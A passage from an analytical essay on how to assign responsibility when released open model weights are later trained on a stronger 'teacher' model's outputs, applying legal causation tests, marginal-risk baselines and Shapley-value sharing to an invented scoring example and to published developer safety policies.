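A releaser might also argue that someone else was responsible for the later teacher. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the classic account of when a later act relieves an earlier actor of responsibility. They hold that when someone acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the circumstances in order to bring about a harm, that act normally counts as the cause of the harm, and what others did earlier does not.

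In one of their examples, a person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, that person caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

The example seems to fit the releaser's case. Weights that would have stopped at 48 resemble the dying flames, the later teacher resembles the petrol, and the modifier resembles the person who pours it. The teacher's provider is more like a filling station that sold the petrol for ordinary purposes and may have forbidden this use. If there is a voluntary intervention in Hart and Honoré's sense, it is the act of the modifier who trains a model for harm, or of the person who later uses it for harm, rather than the building of a better teacher.

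Treating the modifier's choice to train the weights as the intervening act weakens the releaser's argument, because that choice is just as deliberate with a teacher from release day as with one from two years later. In the invented example, somebody must also choose to train the weights to gain the 10 points available on release day. If a voluntary act relieves the releaser of responsibility for the last 17 points, it does the same for those 10 and for the removal of refusals. Hart and Honoré's principle therefore gives no reason to remove the later teacher in particular. Applied consistently, it leaves the releaser responsible for little beyond what the model does as shipped, and perhaps not even that, since misusing the shipped model is also a voluntary act. OpenAI did not take this view when it decided whether to publish the gpt-oss weights, and counted what a determined adversary could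 do to them.

Some modifiers cause harm without intending to. The gpt-oss study notes that dangerous capability can be a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity. Suppose a modifier trains the released weights on a later teacher's outputs to build a security tool, and the tool accidentally damages a hospital's network. Nobody chose that outcome, so the modifier's training is closer to a natural event than to a deliberate act of harm, and the releaser can't point to a deliberate wrongdoer.

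Hart and Honoré also recognise that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do wrong. Someone who agrees to lock a house and leaves it open may have to answer for a burglary, even though the burglar acted freely, because the purpose of locking it was to keep burglars out. A releaser is in a similar position only if it had a duty to guard against later modification. The two sides' underlying disagreement is about whether such a duty exists, which the principle about voluntary acts can't establish.

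A coincidence can break the causal link without anyone intending harm. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, one man knocks another down, and at that moment a tree falls and kills him. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death. A releaser could compare the later teacher to the tree, since it was independent of the release and happened to combine with it. This comparison is better than the one with petrol because it concerns the teacher itself and doesn't require a malicious provider. But a coincidence has to be very unlikely, so the argument fails if anyone publishing weights should have expected stronger teachers to appear.

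### How predictable stronger teachers are

Closed models have stayed ahead of open ones for years, so a developer releasing an open model can expect stronger models to exist as potential teachers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lead at four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Other estimates vary with the skill measured and the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

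| Estimate | Models or period | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the gap is six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

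The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability in its earlier internal tests, so its newer figure suggests that open models are catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it was released, though still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

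Distillation is also routine, and developers such as DeepSeek and Ai2 practise it openly. Malicious modification is also common enough to expect. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer releasing a model in 2026 could hardly claim to be surprised that a stronger teacher appeared or that someone trained the released model on its outputs. It is less clear how much the developer could have known about the particular teacher's date, strength and accessibility, and the answer differs for each.

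A later teacher's release date is the easiest thing to foresee about it. When OpenAI released open weights on 5 August 2025, it must have known that GPT-5 was about to appear. Other developers could not have known OpenAI's plans, but they could have seen how often it released models. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Anyone who published weights during that period could expect a new potential teacher from OpenAI alone within a few months.

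A later teacher's strength is harder to predict. General scores follow a fairly steady trend, but hazardous skills can rise suddenly. AISI describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Developers can misjudge even their own models. Z.AI wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber capability developed faster than it had expected, although Z.AI controlled the training and could observe it. A releaser forecasting a competitor's model two years ahead has far less information, and must also estimate how much of the teacher's skill a model built on its own weights could learn.

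This uncertainty gives the releaser a much better excuse for failing to predict a score of exactly 65 than for failing to allow for a score that high. A developer that knows such forecasts are often wrong has a reason to set its margin for an outcome worse than its best guess.

Accessibility is the least predictable, because it depends on other companies' decisions. A teacher provider may hide the model's reasoning, block dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts or never offer its strongest model to the public. These barriers may not keep the best teachers out of a modifier's reach for long, though a releaser might reasonably expect them to. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an Axios article, reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had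 then been available for only about two months. Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment, and the suggestion remains an allegation.

The gap between closed and open models provides firmer evidence. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, the barriers around a closed teacher delay a modifier only by months, until an open model about as capable can be downloaded and used without the provider's restrictions. At the end of the two years in the invented example, a modifier could use an open teacher as strong as the best closed model available about 17 to 20 months after the release. That assumes other developers keep publishing weights at the same pace, which they may not do if open models come to look too dangerous. A modifier with such a teacher might also use it instead of training the older weights, unless those weights are much cheaper to run.

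After a disaster, investigators will know which teacher mattered, and its role will probably seem more predictable than it did at the time. A forecast written before the release would be fairer evidence of what was foreseeable. Zhang argues that developers often leave the adversary in their tests implicit, and proposes that they specify six of its attributes in advance, including its money and time horizon, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial.

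A releaser could extend this by recording which teachers it expected, when it expected them, and which of their outputs it thought a modifier could get. The gpt-oss study is unusually clear about its adversary's skills and budget, but it does not state how long that adversary would be willing to wait, which matters because waiting is an inexpensive way to get a better teacher.

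## What would have happened without the release

The releaser's defence is to compare the result with what the released weights would have achieved without the later teacher. A critic can instead keep the teacher and remove the release. The modifier would then have trained other open weights, built a model from scratch or given up. In the invented example, substitute open weights trained with the same data and teacher score 58 and the released weights score 65, so the release adds 7 points.

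Without the release, the score would have been 65 minus seven, or 58. This is below the hazard threshold of 60, so nobody would have had an unacceptably dangerous open model. Crossing the threshold therefore depended on the release, though it also depended on the later teacher. The seven points are only a fifth of the 35-point post-release gain, so the releaser would bear little responsibility under a rule that assigns it in proportion to points. The releaser would bear much more under a rule that assigns it to whoever tips the score over the threshold.

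The severe verdict depends on a 2-point gap between the substitute's score and the threshold. If the substitute's score has a standard error of 2 points, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that its true score is at least 60, in which case the modifier would have crossed the threshold anyway.

### The modifier's alternatives

Few of the people who modify open models could train a comparable model from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. The adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could not afford to train a leading model, though a government could.

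A modifier who gives up on training can still use the teacher directly, which scores 20 with its safeguards on, so for them the release adds 45 points instead of 7. If 70% of modifiers would have switched to the substitute and 30% would have given up, the release adds 18.4 points on average. But the average is a poor guide to the public danger, because a single modifier who trains the substitute and posts the result gives everyone a model that scores 58. The 45-point figure applies to the public only if nobody would have trained and posted the substitute.

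The substitute must also be one that people would use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

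If a famous developer had not released its model's weights, some modifiers would never have found an obscure substitute or managed to run it, because it lacks the tutorials and software that a famous developer's model attracts. A modifier who has both models can merge them or use each for the part of a task it does better. The proper comparison is then between the substitute alone and the two together, so a release could add to the danger even if the released model scored below the substitute.

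### Why the date of the comparison matters

The table compares the released weights with the substitute at each stage of the invented example.

| Stage | Released weights | Substitute | Added by the release | Over the threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day, best training possible | 40 | 36 | 4 | Neither |
| Two years later, no stronger teacher | 48 | 43 | 5 | Neither |
| Two years later, with the later teacher | 65 | 58 | 7 | Released weights only |

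On release day, the released model scores 4 points higher than the substitute, and both are far below the threshold. A releaser could honestly report this and conclude that publication changes very little. But the difference later grows because the released weights respond better to further training, which a release-day comparison cannot measure. They gain 1 point more than the substitute from later data and methods, and 2 points more from the later teacher.

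The difference can also shrink. Other developers keep publishing weights, so after two years the modifier would probably have a better substitute than on release day. If another company's newer weights reached 66 with the same teacher, the older release would add nothing by then. An investigator judging whether a particular harm would have happened anyway should therefore use the substitutes available when the modifier did the training. A developer deciding whether to release weights has to estimate the difference over the whole period in which people might use them.

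Some newer models may exist only because of the release. Developers may have built them from the released weights or trained them on the released model's outputs, as DeepSeek did when it trained Qwen and Llama models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. An estimate of what would have happened without the release must therefore exclude whatever later models gained from it. Competitors may also have published their own weights in response to the release. If so, their models are weaker evidence that someone else would have released an equivalent model anyway.

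### Capability brought forward in time

A release may change when a dangerous capability becomes available without changing whether it does. If a modifier brings the released weights over 60 in month 22, and somebody would have brought other weights over 60 in month 28 without the release, then the release has brought the capability forward by six months.

If an unrestricted model above the threshold creates a 0.5% chance of disaster each month, six extra months add a chance of about 3%. From month 28, the monthly risk is the same with or without the release, so under this comparison the releaser is responsible for none of it. This is true even if somebody uses the released weights to cause a disaster in month 40.

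The harm from an earlier release date depends on what defenders would have done with the extra time. Suppose the release makes a dangerous capability available in month 22 instead of month 28. If a vaccine or a set of software repairs that removes the danger is ready in month 26, the release exposes the public for four months instead of none. If the defence isn't ready until month 40, the public is exposed for 18 months instead of 12. If it is ready by month 20, the earlier date adds no exposure.

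Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by less than a year, which gives a rough idea of how far a release can bring a capability forward. If a developer published weights as capable as the best closed model, other open models would probably have reached that level within about a year without the release. Weights only slightly better than existing open ones would usually bring a capability forward by much less. However, the estimate comes from general benchmarks, and the delay for a particular hazardous skill could be longer or shorter. The estimate also reflects a period in which several companies were publishing strong models, and if they stopped, the next strong open model might take years.

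### The origins of marginal risk

The substitute comparison is a version of marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that urged people to judge open models by the risk they add to that of closed models or older technology. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a framework with six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

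1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models.
4. Show what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step can change the conclusion. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model's answer alone is not evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that these studies did not provide enough evidence to show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

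They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. The marginal risk was considerable, in their judgment, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets people without editing skills produce them on an ordinary laptop.

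The finding on software flaws is out of date as a description of cyber risk. In the Firefox experiment of October 2026, an open model turned published security fixes into working attacks. In the sixth step, analysts allow for such changes by stating their assumptions about future capability and costs.

The framework's baseline can be hypothetical or the present state of the world, so an analyst could compare two futures with the same later teacher. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the framework alone can't settle a release decision. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing, or account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

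The marginal-risk approach spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. But in its successor a year later, Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk one possible approach, and warn that it is complex to estimate and that individually acceptable increases in risk can compound.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

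*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

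In the invented example, suppose a person with a search engine and no modern AI would score 5. The modified weights add 60 points over this pre-AI baseline. The best training possible on release day adds 4 points over a post-AI baseline from that day. The 60 points measure how far the danger has risen since before modern AI, including progress the releaser had no part in, while the 4 points measure what one publication adds to a world that may already be dangerous.

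When a post-AI baseline includes closed models, it has to be limited to the help that people can obtain from them, which depends on how well their safeguards work. The later teacher scores 80 without its safeguards, but people can obtain only 20 points' worth of help. A releaser who used 80 as the baseline could wrongly conclude that weights reaching 65 add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues make the corresponding point against critics of openness, who may assume that a closed model is safe when its safeguards are easy to evade.

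Tse and colleagues base their precautions partly on how an open model compares with closed ones. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level. If closed models keep improving, an open model could qualify for lighter measures despite being more dangerous than one that needed intensive testing a few years earlier. To guard against this, they also recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a fixed red line.

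### Company policies in October 2025

Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety policies that thirteen AI organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Date of policy | Role of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
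| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, if overall risk did not rise meaningfully and its own safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security for a model not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
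| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Most of these provisions were recent. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed such an adjustment only in an extreme emergency, and the first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not mention competitors' models in this way. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the other companies may also have changed theirs since the review.

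Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk if a competitor had an unsafe model, and OpenAI argued that such a model limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would first have to establish that the competitor's model was as capable and less well protected, which is hard to do from outside. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can download and test them, but even then it is hard to show that total risk would not rise.

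Meta's rule is the closest to the substitute comparison. In the invented example, the released weights would meet Meta's critical threshold because the substitute reaches only 58. If the substitute reached 60, the weights would not meet the threshold, even though they would still score 65. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Microsoft's policy lets its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

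### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new open model may add at most 5 points to the best score anyone can already reach with open weights. The best score starts at 36. Six releases that add 4 points each all comply, and together they bring the score to 60. If $s_0$ is the starting score and $s_n$ the score after $n$ releases, then

$$(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)+\dots+(s_n-s_{n-1}) = s_n-s_0$$

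The rule limits each bracket on the left, but it limits the total only if it also limits the number of releases. A developer that wants to add 8 points can comply by publishing twice. More developers can also mean more steps in the same period. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic because each increase is too small to cause alarm.

Other industries use relative baselines with less trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system has to match the safest practice available, so the standard tightens as practice improves. If an open model only has to be no more dangerous than the most dangerous weights already available, the standard loosens whenever more dangerous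 weights are released. The older weights also stay in circulation, whereas a new signalling system usually replaces the old one.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that risk needn't rise with capability scores, because society also adapts. Open models can help, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. If defences improve as fast as capability, the sixth release may be no more dangerous than the first. This is a good reason to measure risk as well as capability, but the argument requires evidence about defences, which a comparison between two models doesn't provide.

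Measuring every release against a fixed baseline avoids the drift. Against the original 36, the total increase reaches 24 points with the sixth release, and developers can compare that total with a limit set in advance. An absolute limit also avoids the drift and needs no baseline. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. With these remedies, developers can still compare a release with its substitutes to estimate what it adds, but they don't use that comparison as the only test of whether to publish.

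### Whether "others would do it" is an excuse

Some critics reject the reasoning altogether. They argue that a laboratory with poor containment cannot justify continuing to risk a pandemic by pointing out that another laboratory's containment is just as poor. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

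In both examples, the second party adds risk of its own, so a correct calculation of marginal risk is enough to reject the excuse. Two laboratories that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic have a combined chance of almost 2%, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Accidents with AI models add up in the same way. When more models are in use, more people receive bad medical advice, even if a competitor's model gives it too.

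Deliberate misuse is different because one model can replace another. A terrorist who already has weights that reach 65 may gain little from a second set that does the same. If two companies publish such weights independently, each can truthfully say that the threshold would have been crossed without its release. The comparison then attributes the dangerous capability to neither company, although it would not have been available if both had withheld their weights.

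The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of publishing weights that a modifier will bring over the threshold. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 75%, so each developer's marginal contribution is 12.5 percentage points. The three contributions add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the risk the group creates.

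In an example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. The example supports judging those who released model weights as a group when removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome.

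A releaser can answer that it controls only its own decision. If it holds back while its competitors publish, the public faces the same danger and loses whatever benefits the withheld model would have brought. This argument is serious when an equivalent model is already available for download, but much weaker when the releaser is only predicting that somebody else will publish one. Companies have a commercial reason to believe such predictions, and if they all act on the same prediction, they make it true. A developer that would prefer everyone to hold back could offer to do so if its competitors do too.

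### Comparing a tuned model with untuned substitutes

Malicious fine-tuning creates a bias in the substitute comparison when a developer tunes only its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Let $R$ be the score of the released weights and $S$ that of the substitute. The comparison gives $R_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{shipped}}$, whereas the marginal capability is $R_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{tuned}}$. The error is therefore

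$$(R_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{shipped}})-(R_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{tuned}})=S_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{shipped}}$$

Comparing the released model after treatment with the substitute as shipped overstates the difference by the amount the substitute would have gained from the same treatment. In the invented example, suppose the substitute scores 25 as shipped. On release day this unequal comparison gives 40 − 25, or 15 points, although the true difference is 4. Part of the 11-point error may come from the shipped substitute's refusals.

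Comparing a tuned model with untuned competitors exaggerates what the release adds. If the tuned model still does no better, that finding is stronger than it looks, because the model would probably do no better against tuned competitors either. The comparison also makes models already in circulation look safer than they are. A developer that finds its tuned model slightly ahead may conclude that the danger begins with its own release, even though modifiers could already have reached the same score by tuning older weights.

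Unequal treatment can also favour the developer. People often publish versions of popular open models with the safeguards removed. If the developer compares its model as shipped, which scores 30, with a fully tuned substitute that scores 36, the release appears 6 points less capable than what people already have, even though it is 4 points more capable when both are tuned equally.

Using the same training recipe for both models may not make the comparison fair. The developer knows its own weights well and will have chosen data and settings that suit them. The best teacher for one base may also not be the best for another. The developer may also try many versions of its own model and only one of the substitute. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten equally good attempts will score about 3 points higher on average than a single attempt, which is almost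 as large as the true 4-point difference on release day.

A fairer test gives each model the same computing budget, the same number of attempts and a choice of several teachers, then compares the best results. Tuning every competitor this way is expensive, but testing one or two of the strongest open models would usually be enough, because a modifier would most likely choose one of those.

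## When the weights and the teacher are both necessary

In the invented example, the best model scores 58 without the release, 48 without the later teacher and 65 with both, so it passes the hazard threshold of 60 only with both. The teacher provider can therefore make the same defence as the releaser, and truthfully say that its outputs would not have produced an open model above 60 without the release.

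Legal analysis of causation usually starts with the but-for test, under which an act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Releasing the weights and providing the teacher both meet this test, because both were necessary. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so neither party has a defence under the test by pointing to the other.

### Contributions that do not add up

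When harm comes in degrees, the but-for test also limits how much of it each party is responsible for. Removing the release lowers the score by 7 points and removing the teacher lowers it by 17, a total of 24. But with neither, the substitute still reaches 43 through two years of public data and methods, so the release and the teacher together added only 22. The extra 2 points are the interaction, which the test counts twice because it disappears if either contribution is missing. If the harm is crossing the threshold, the test counts all of it twice, because removing either contribution would have prevented it.

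The excess can be much larger when each added unit does more harm than the last. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, describe two firms that are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, where the damage equals the square of their total emissions. One emits 15 units and the other 25, so the damage is 1,600. It would have been 375 lower if only the first firm had kept to its limit, and 975 lower if only the second had. These reductions add up to 1,350, but the damage would have fallen by only 1,200 if both had complied.

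In this example, the comparison world removes only the firms' excess emissions. Lando and Schweizer report near agreement that courts apply the test this way, removing a party's carelessness and leaving the rest of its activity in place. They borrow an example about a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. If a ball crosses the wall at eleven feet and hurts someone, the injury would have happened even with a ten-foot wall, though not if no one had been playing cricket.

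Likewise, a developer that releases weights can be a cause of the later dangerous model even if its carelessness is not. Suppose a careful developer would have filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and the filtered weights would have reached 62 with the later teacher. Publishing the weights is then a but-for cause of crossing 60, but failing to filter the data is not. If the filtered weights would have reached only 59, both are but-for causes.

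### When either of two bases would have been enough

Suppose a second developer's weights reach 66 with the same teacher, and modifiers train both sets and post the results. Neither release then counts as a cause under the but-for test, because each would have been enough without the other. The comparison with substitutes gave the same result. The teacher still counts as a cause, because both sets of weights depend on it.

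Lawyers know this problem from cases about fires. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) takes an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Two campers each leave a fire burning in a dry forest. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Ferey and Dehez argue that clearing both campers violates common sense. In another of their examples, three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, though any two could have done so, which means no one person's action was necessary or sufficient.

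The best-known remedy is the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Wright (1985) developed in *Causation in Tort Law* from earlier work by Hart and Honoré. An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of things that actually happened, and that set was enough to produce the harm but would not have been without the act. The first release, the teacher and the training that combined them form such a set, because they would not have been enough without the release. The second release belongs to a similar set of its own, so both releases are causes. In the car example, any two people form a sufficient set, so all three are causes. In the original example, where the release and the teacher are both necessary, the test counts both as causes, as expected.

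By 2001 most scholars preferred Wright's account to Hart and Honoré's, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001) in *Causation and the Law*. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) objects that reasoning from sets lets courts find causation where someone's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm. Such reasoning does allow this in the case of the three people and the car, where the result seems right. The objection is stronger for trivial contributions. A small public dataset that adds a tenth of a point could be necessary to some set of contributions that only just reaches 60, and the NESS test alone would then make the dataset's author a cause in the same sense as the releaser.

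*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) makes the deeper criticism that the test never defines "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern asks why the list of conditions should stop there, since Pamela must also lack immunity and nobody must give her an antidote.

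A list of everything that was necessary for a dangerous model would be just as hard to limit, since it would include the processors, the training software and the provider's failure to close an account. Attribution also depends on the outcome under investigation. If an attacker used the model built on the first developer's weights, the second release is like the poisoned tea. It helped make a dangerous model publicly available but had no part in that attack.

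Halpern takes another difficult case from Wright's work. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge 15 units or nothing, the second made no difference whichever it did. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second's 13 would then have been decisive, so the second factory counts as a cause.

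Teachers raise the same difficulty, because a provider can offer more or less of a model. Suppose a stronger teacher raises the substitute to 63 and the released weights to 70. If the provider could only offer the full teacher or nothing, the release never determines whether the score passes 60. But if the provider could have offered a restricted version that raised the substitute to 57 and the released weights to 64, the release would have determined the result in that case, so it counts as a cause. Whether the releaser is a cause can therefore depend on options that another company had but never used.

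### Degree of responsibility

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so its degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning vote was decisive, so its degree is 1/6.

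When the weights and the teacher are both necessary, each has a degree of 1. When either of two sets of weights would have been enough, each release has a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to be removed before it became necessary. If any one of ten releases would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/10. For the worker exposed at five asbestos mines, where any two exposures would have been fatal, three mines would have to be removed before the remaining two became necessary, so each mine has a degree of 1/4.

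These numbers add up to 2 when both contributions are necessary and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, so they are not shares of a whole. They can also ignore the size of a contribution. Halpern describes two voters, one with a block of 1,000 votes that can be split and one with a single vote. If both back the winner, the single vote still has a degree of 1/2, because one change to the other voter's block would make it decisive. Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests variants that give weights to the parties or count the ways an act could become decisive.

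If modifiers train only one of the two sufficient sets of weights, each developer's degree of responsibility depends on which set they picked. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1/2 if the analysis rules out the strange possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses, and 1 if it does not. A developer whose equally dangerous weights nobody happened to choose is in Billy's position and bears no responsibility for the harm on this measure, although it had the same reason to leave a margin as the developer whose weights were used.

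Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from "blame", which is the degree of responsibility someone could expect before acting. Suppose a releaser believes there is a 30% chance that no model will cross the threshold, a 50% chance that one will cross it only because of its release, and a 20% chance that modifiers will also get another set of weights across it. The releaser's blame is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.6$. The calculation can use the probabilities the releaser actually held or those it should have held, so what the releaser should have foreseen has to be argued separately. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, and accept that moral judgment requires both.

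### Sharing the points with the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides the credit into shares that add up to the total. Each contribution's share is the rise in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. The averaging removes the advantage of being added last, since the last contribution in any one order gets the credit for the interaction.

| Order | Release | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
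| Release first | 48 − 43 = 5 | 65 − 48 = 17 |
| Teacher first | 65 − 58 = 7 | 58 − 43 = 15 |
| Average | 6 | 16 |

The release receives 6 points and the teacher 16, which together make the 22 points they added. For any number of contributors, if $v(S)$ is the score with the set of contributions $S$, contributor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

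where $n$ is the number of contributors and $|S|$ is the number in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

The argument for this formula is that it follows from a few modest requirements. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), which uses it to divide compensation among companies in a cartel, notes that Shapley and H. P. Young each showed it to be the only rule that meets them. In Young's version, the shares must add up to the total, contributors with identical effects must receive identical shares, and a contributor's share must depend only on what it adds to the others. Ferey and Dehez favor the formula because it gives an amount while agreeing with the NESS test that someone whose act was unnecessary can still have contributed.

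The requirements don't determine which quantity to divide. The calculation above starts from a score of 43, so it divides 22 points rather than the full post-release gain of 35. It also counts every point equally, while a releaser may care only whether the score reaches the threshold of 60. If $v$ is 1 for a score of at least 60 and 0 otherwise, the release gets half of the responsibility, compared with 27% when the points are divided. The table below compares all the methods when the outcome is whether the score reaches 60.

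| Contribution | But-for cause | NESS cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, when both are necessary | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Teacher, when both are necessary | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each of two releases, when either is enough | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Teacher, when either release is enough | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the later data and methods count as a third contribution instead of part of the background, the starting point is the substitute's score of 36 on release day. Two more invented scores are needed for the later teacher without the later data, 50 with the substitute and 56 with the released weights. The release then receives 5.5 points, the data and methods 8, and the teacher 15.5. The release's share has fallen from 27% to 19%, although nothing about the release has changed.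 The dilution is worse with the threshold. If the release, the teacher and the modifier are all necessary, each receives a third, and adding the supplier of computing power to the list reduces that to a quarter.

Every share also depends on counterfactual scores. If the errors in the four scores in the two-way calculation are independent and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the release's 6-point share also has a standard error of 2 points.

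The basic formula does not account for fault. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, connect a weighted version to a two-step process in the Restatement, which apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility. With two parties, each keeps what it would have added alone, and they divide the interaction according to their weights. In the example, the release keeps 5 points and the teacher keeps 15, so fault affects only the remaining 2, and a releaser found wholly at fault would receive 7. In the threshold case, neither contribution achieves anything alone, so fault determines the entire division.

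### Why a fair division may guide prevention badly

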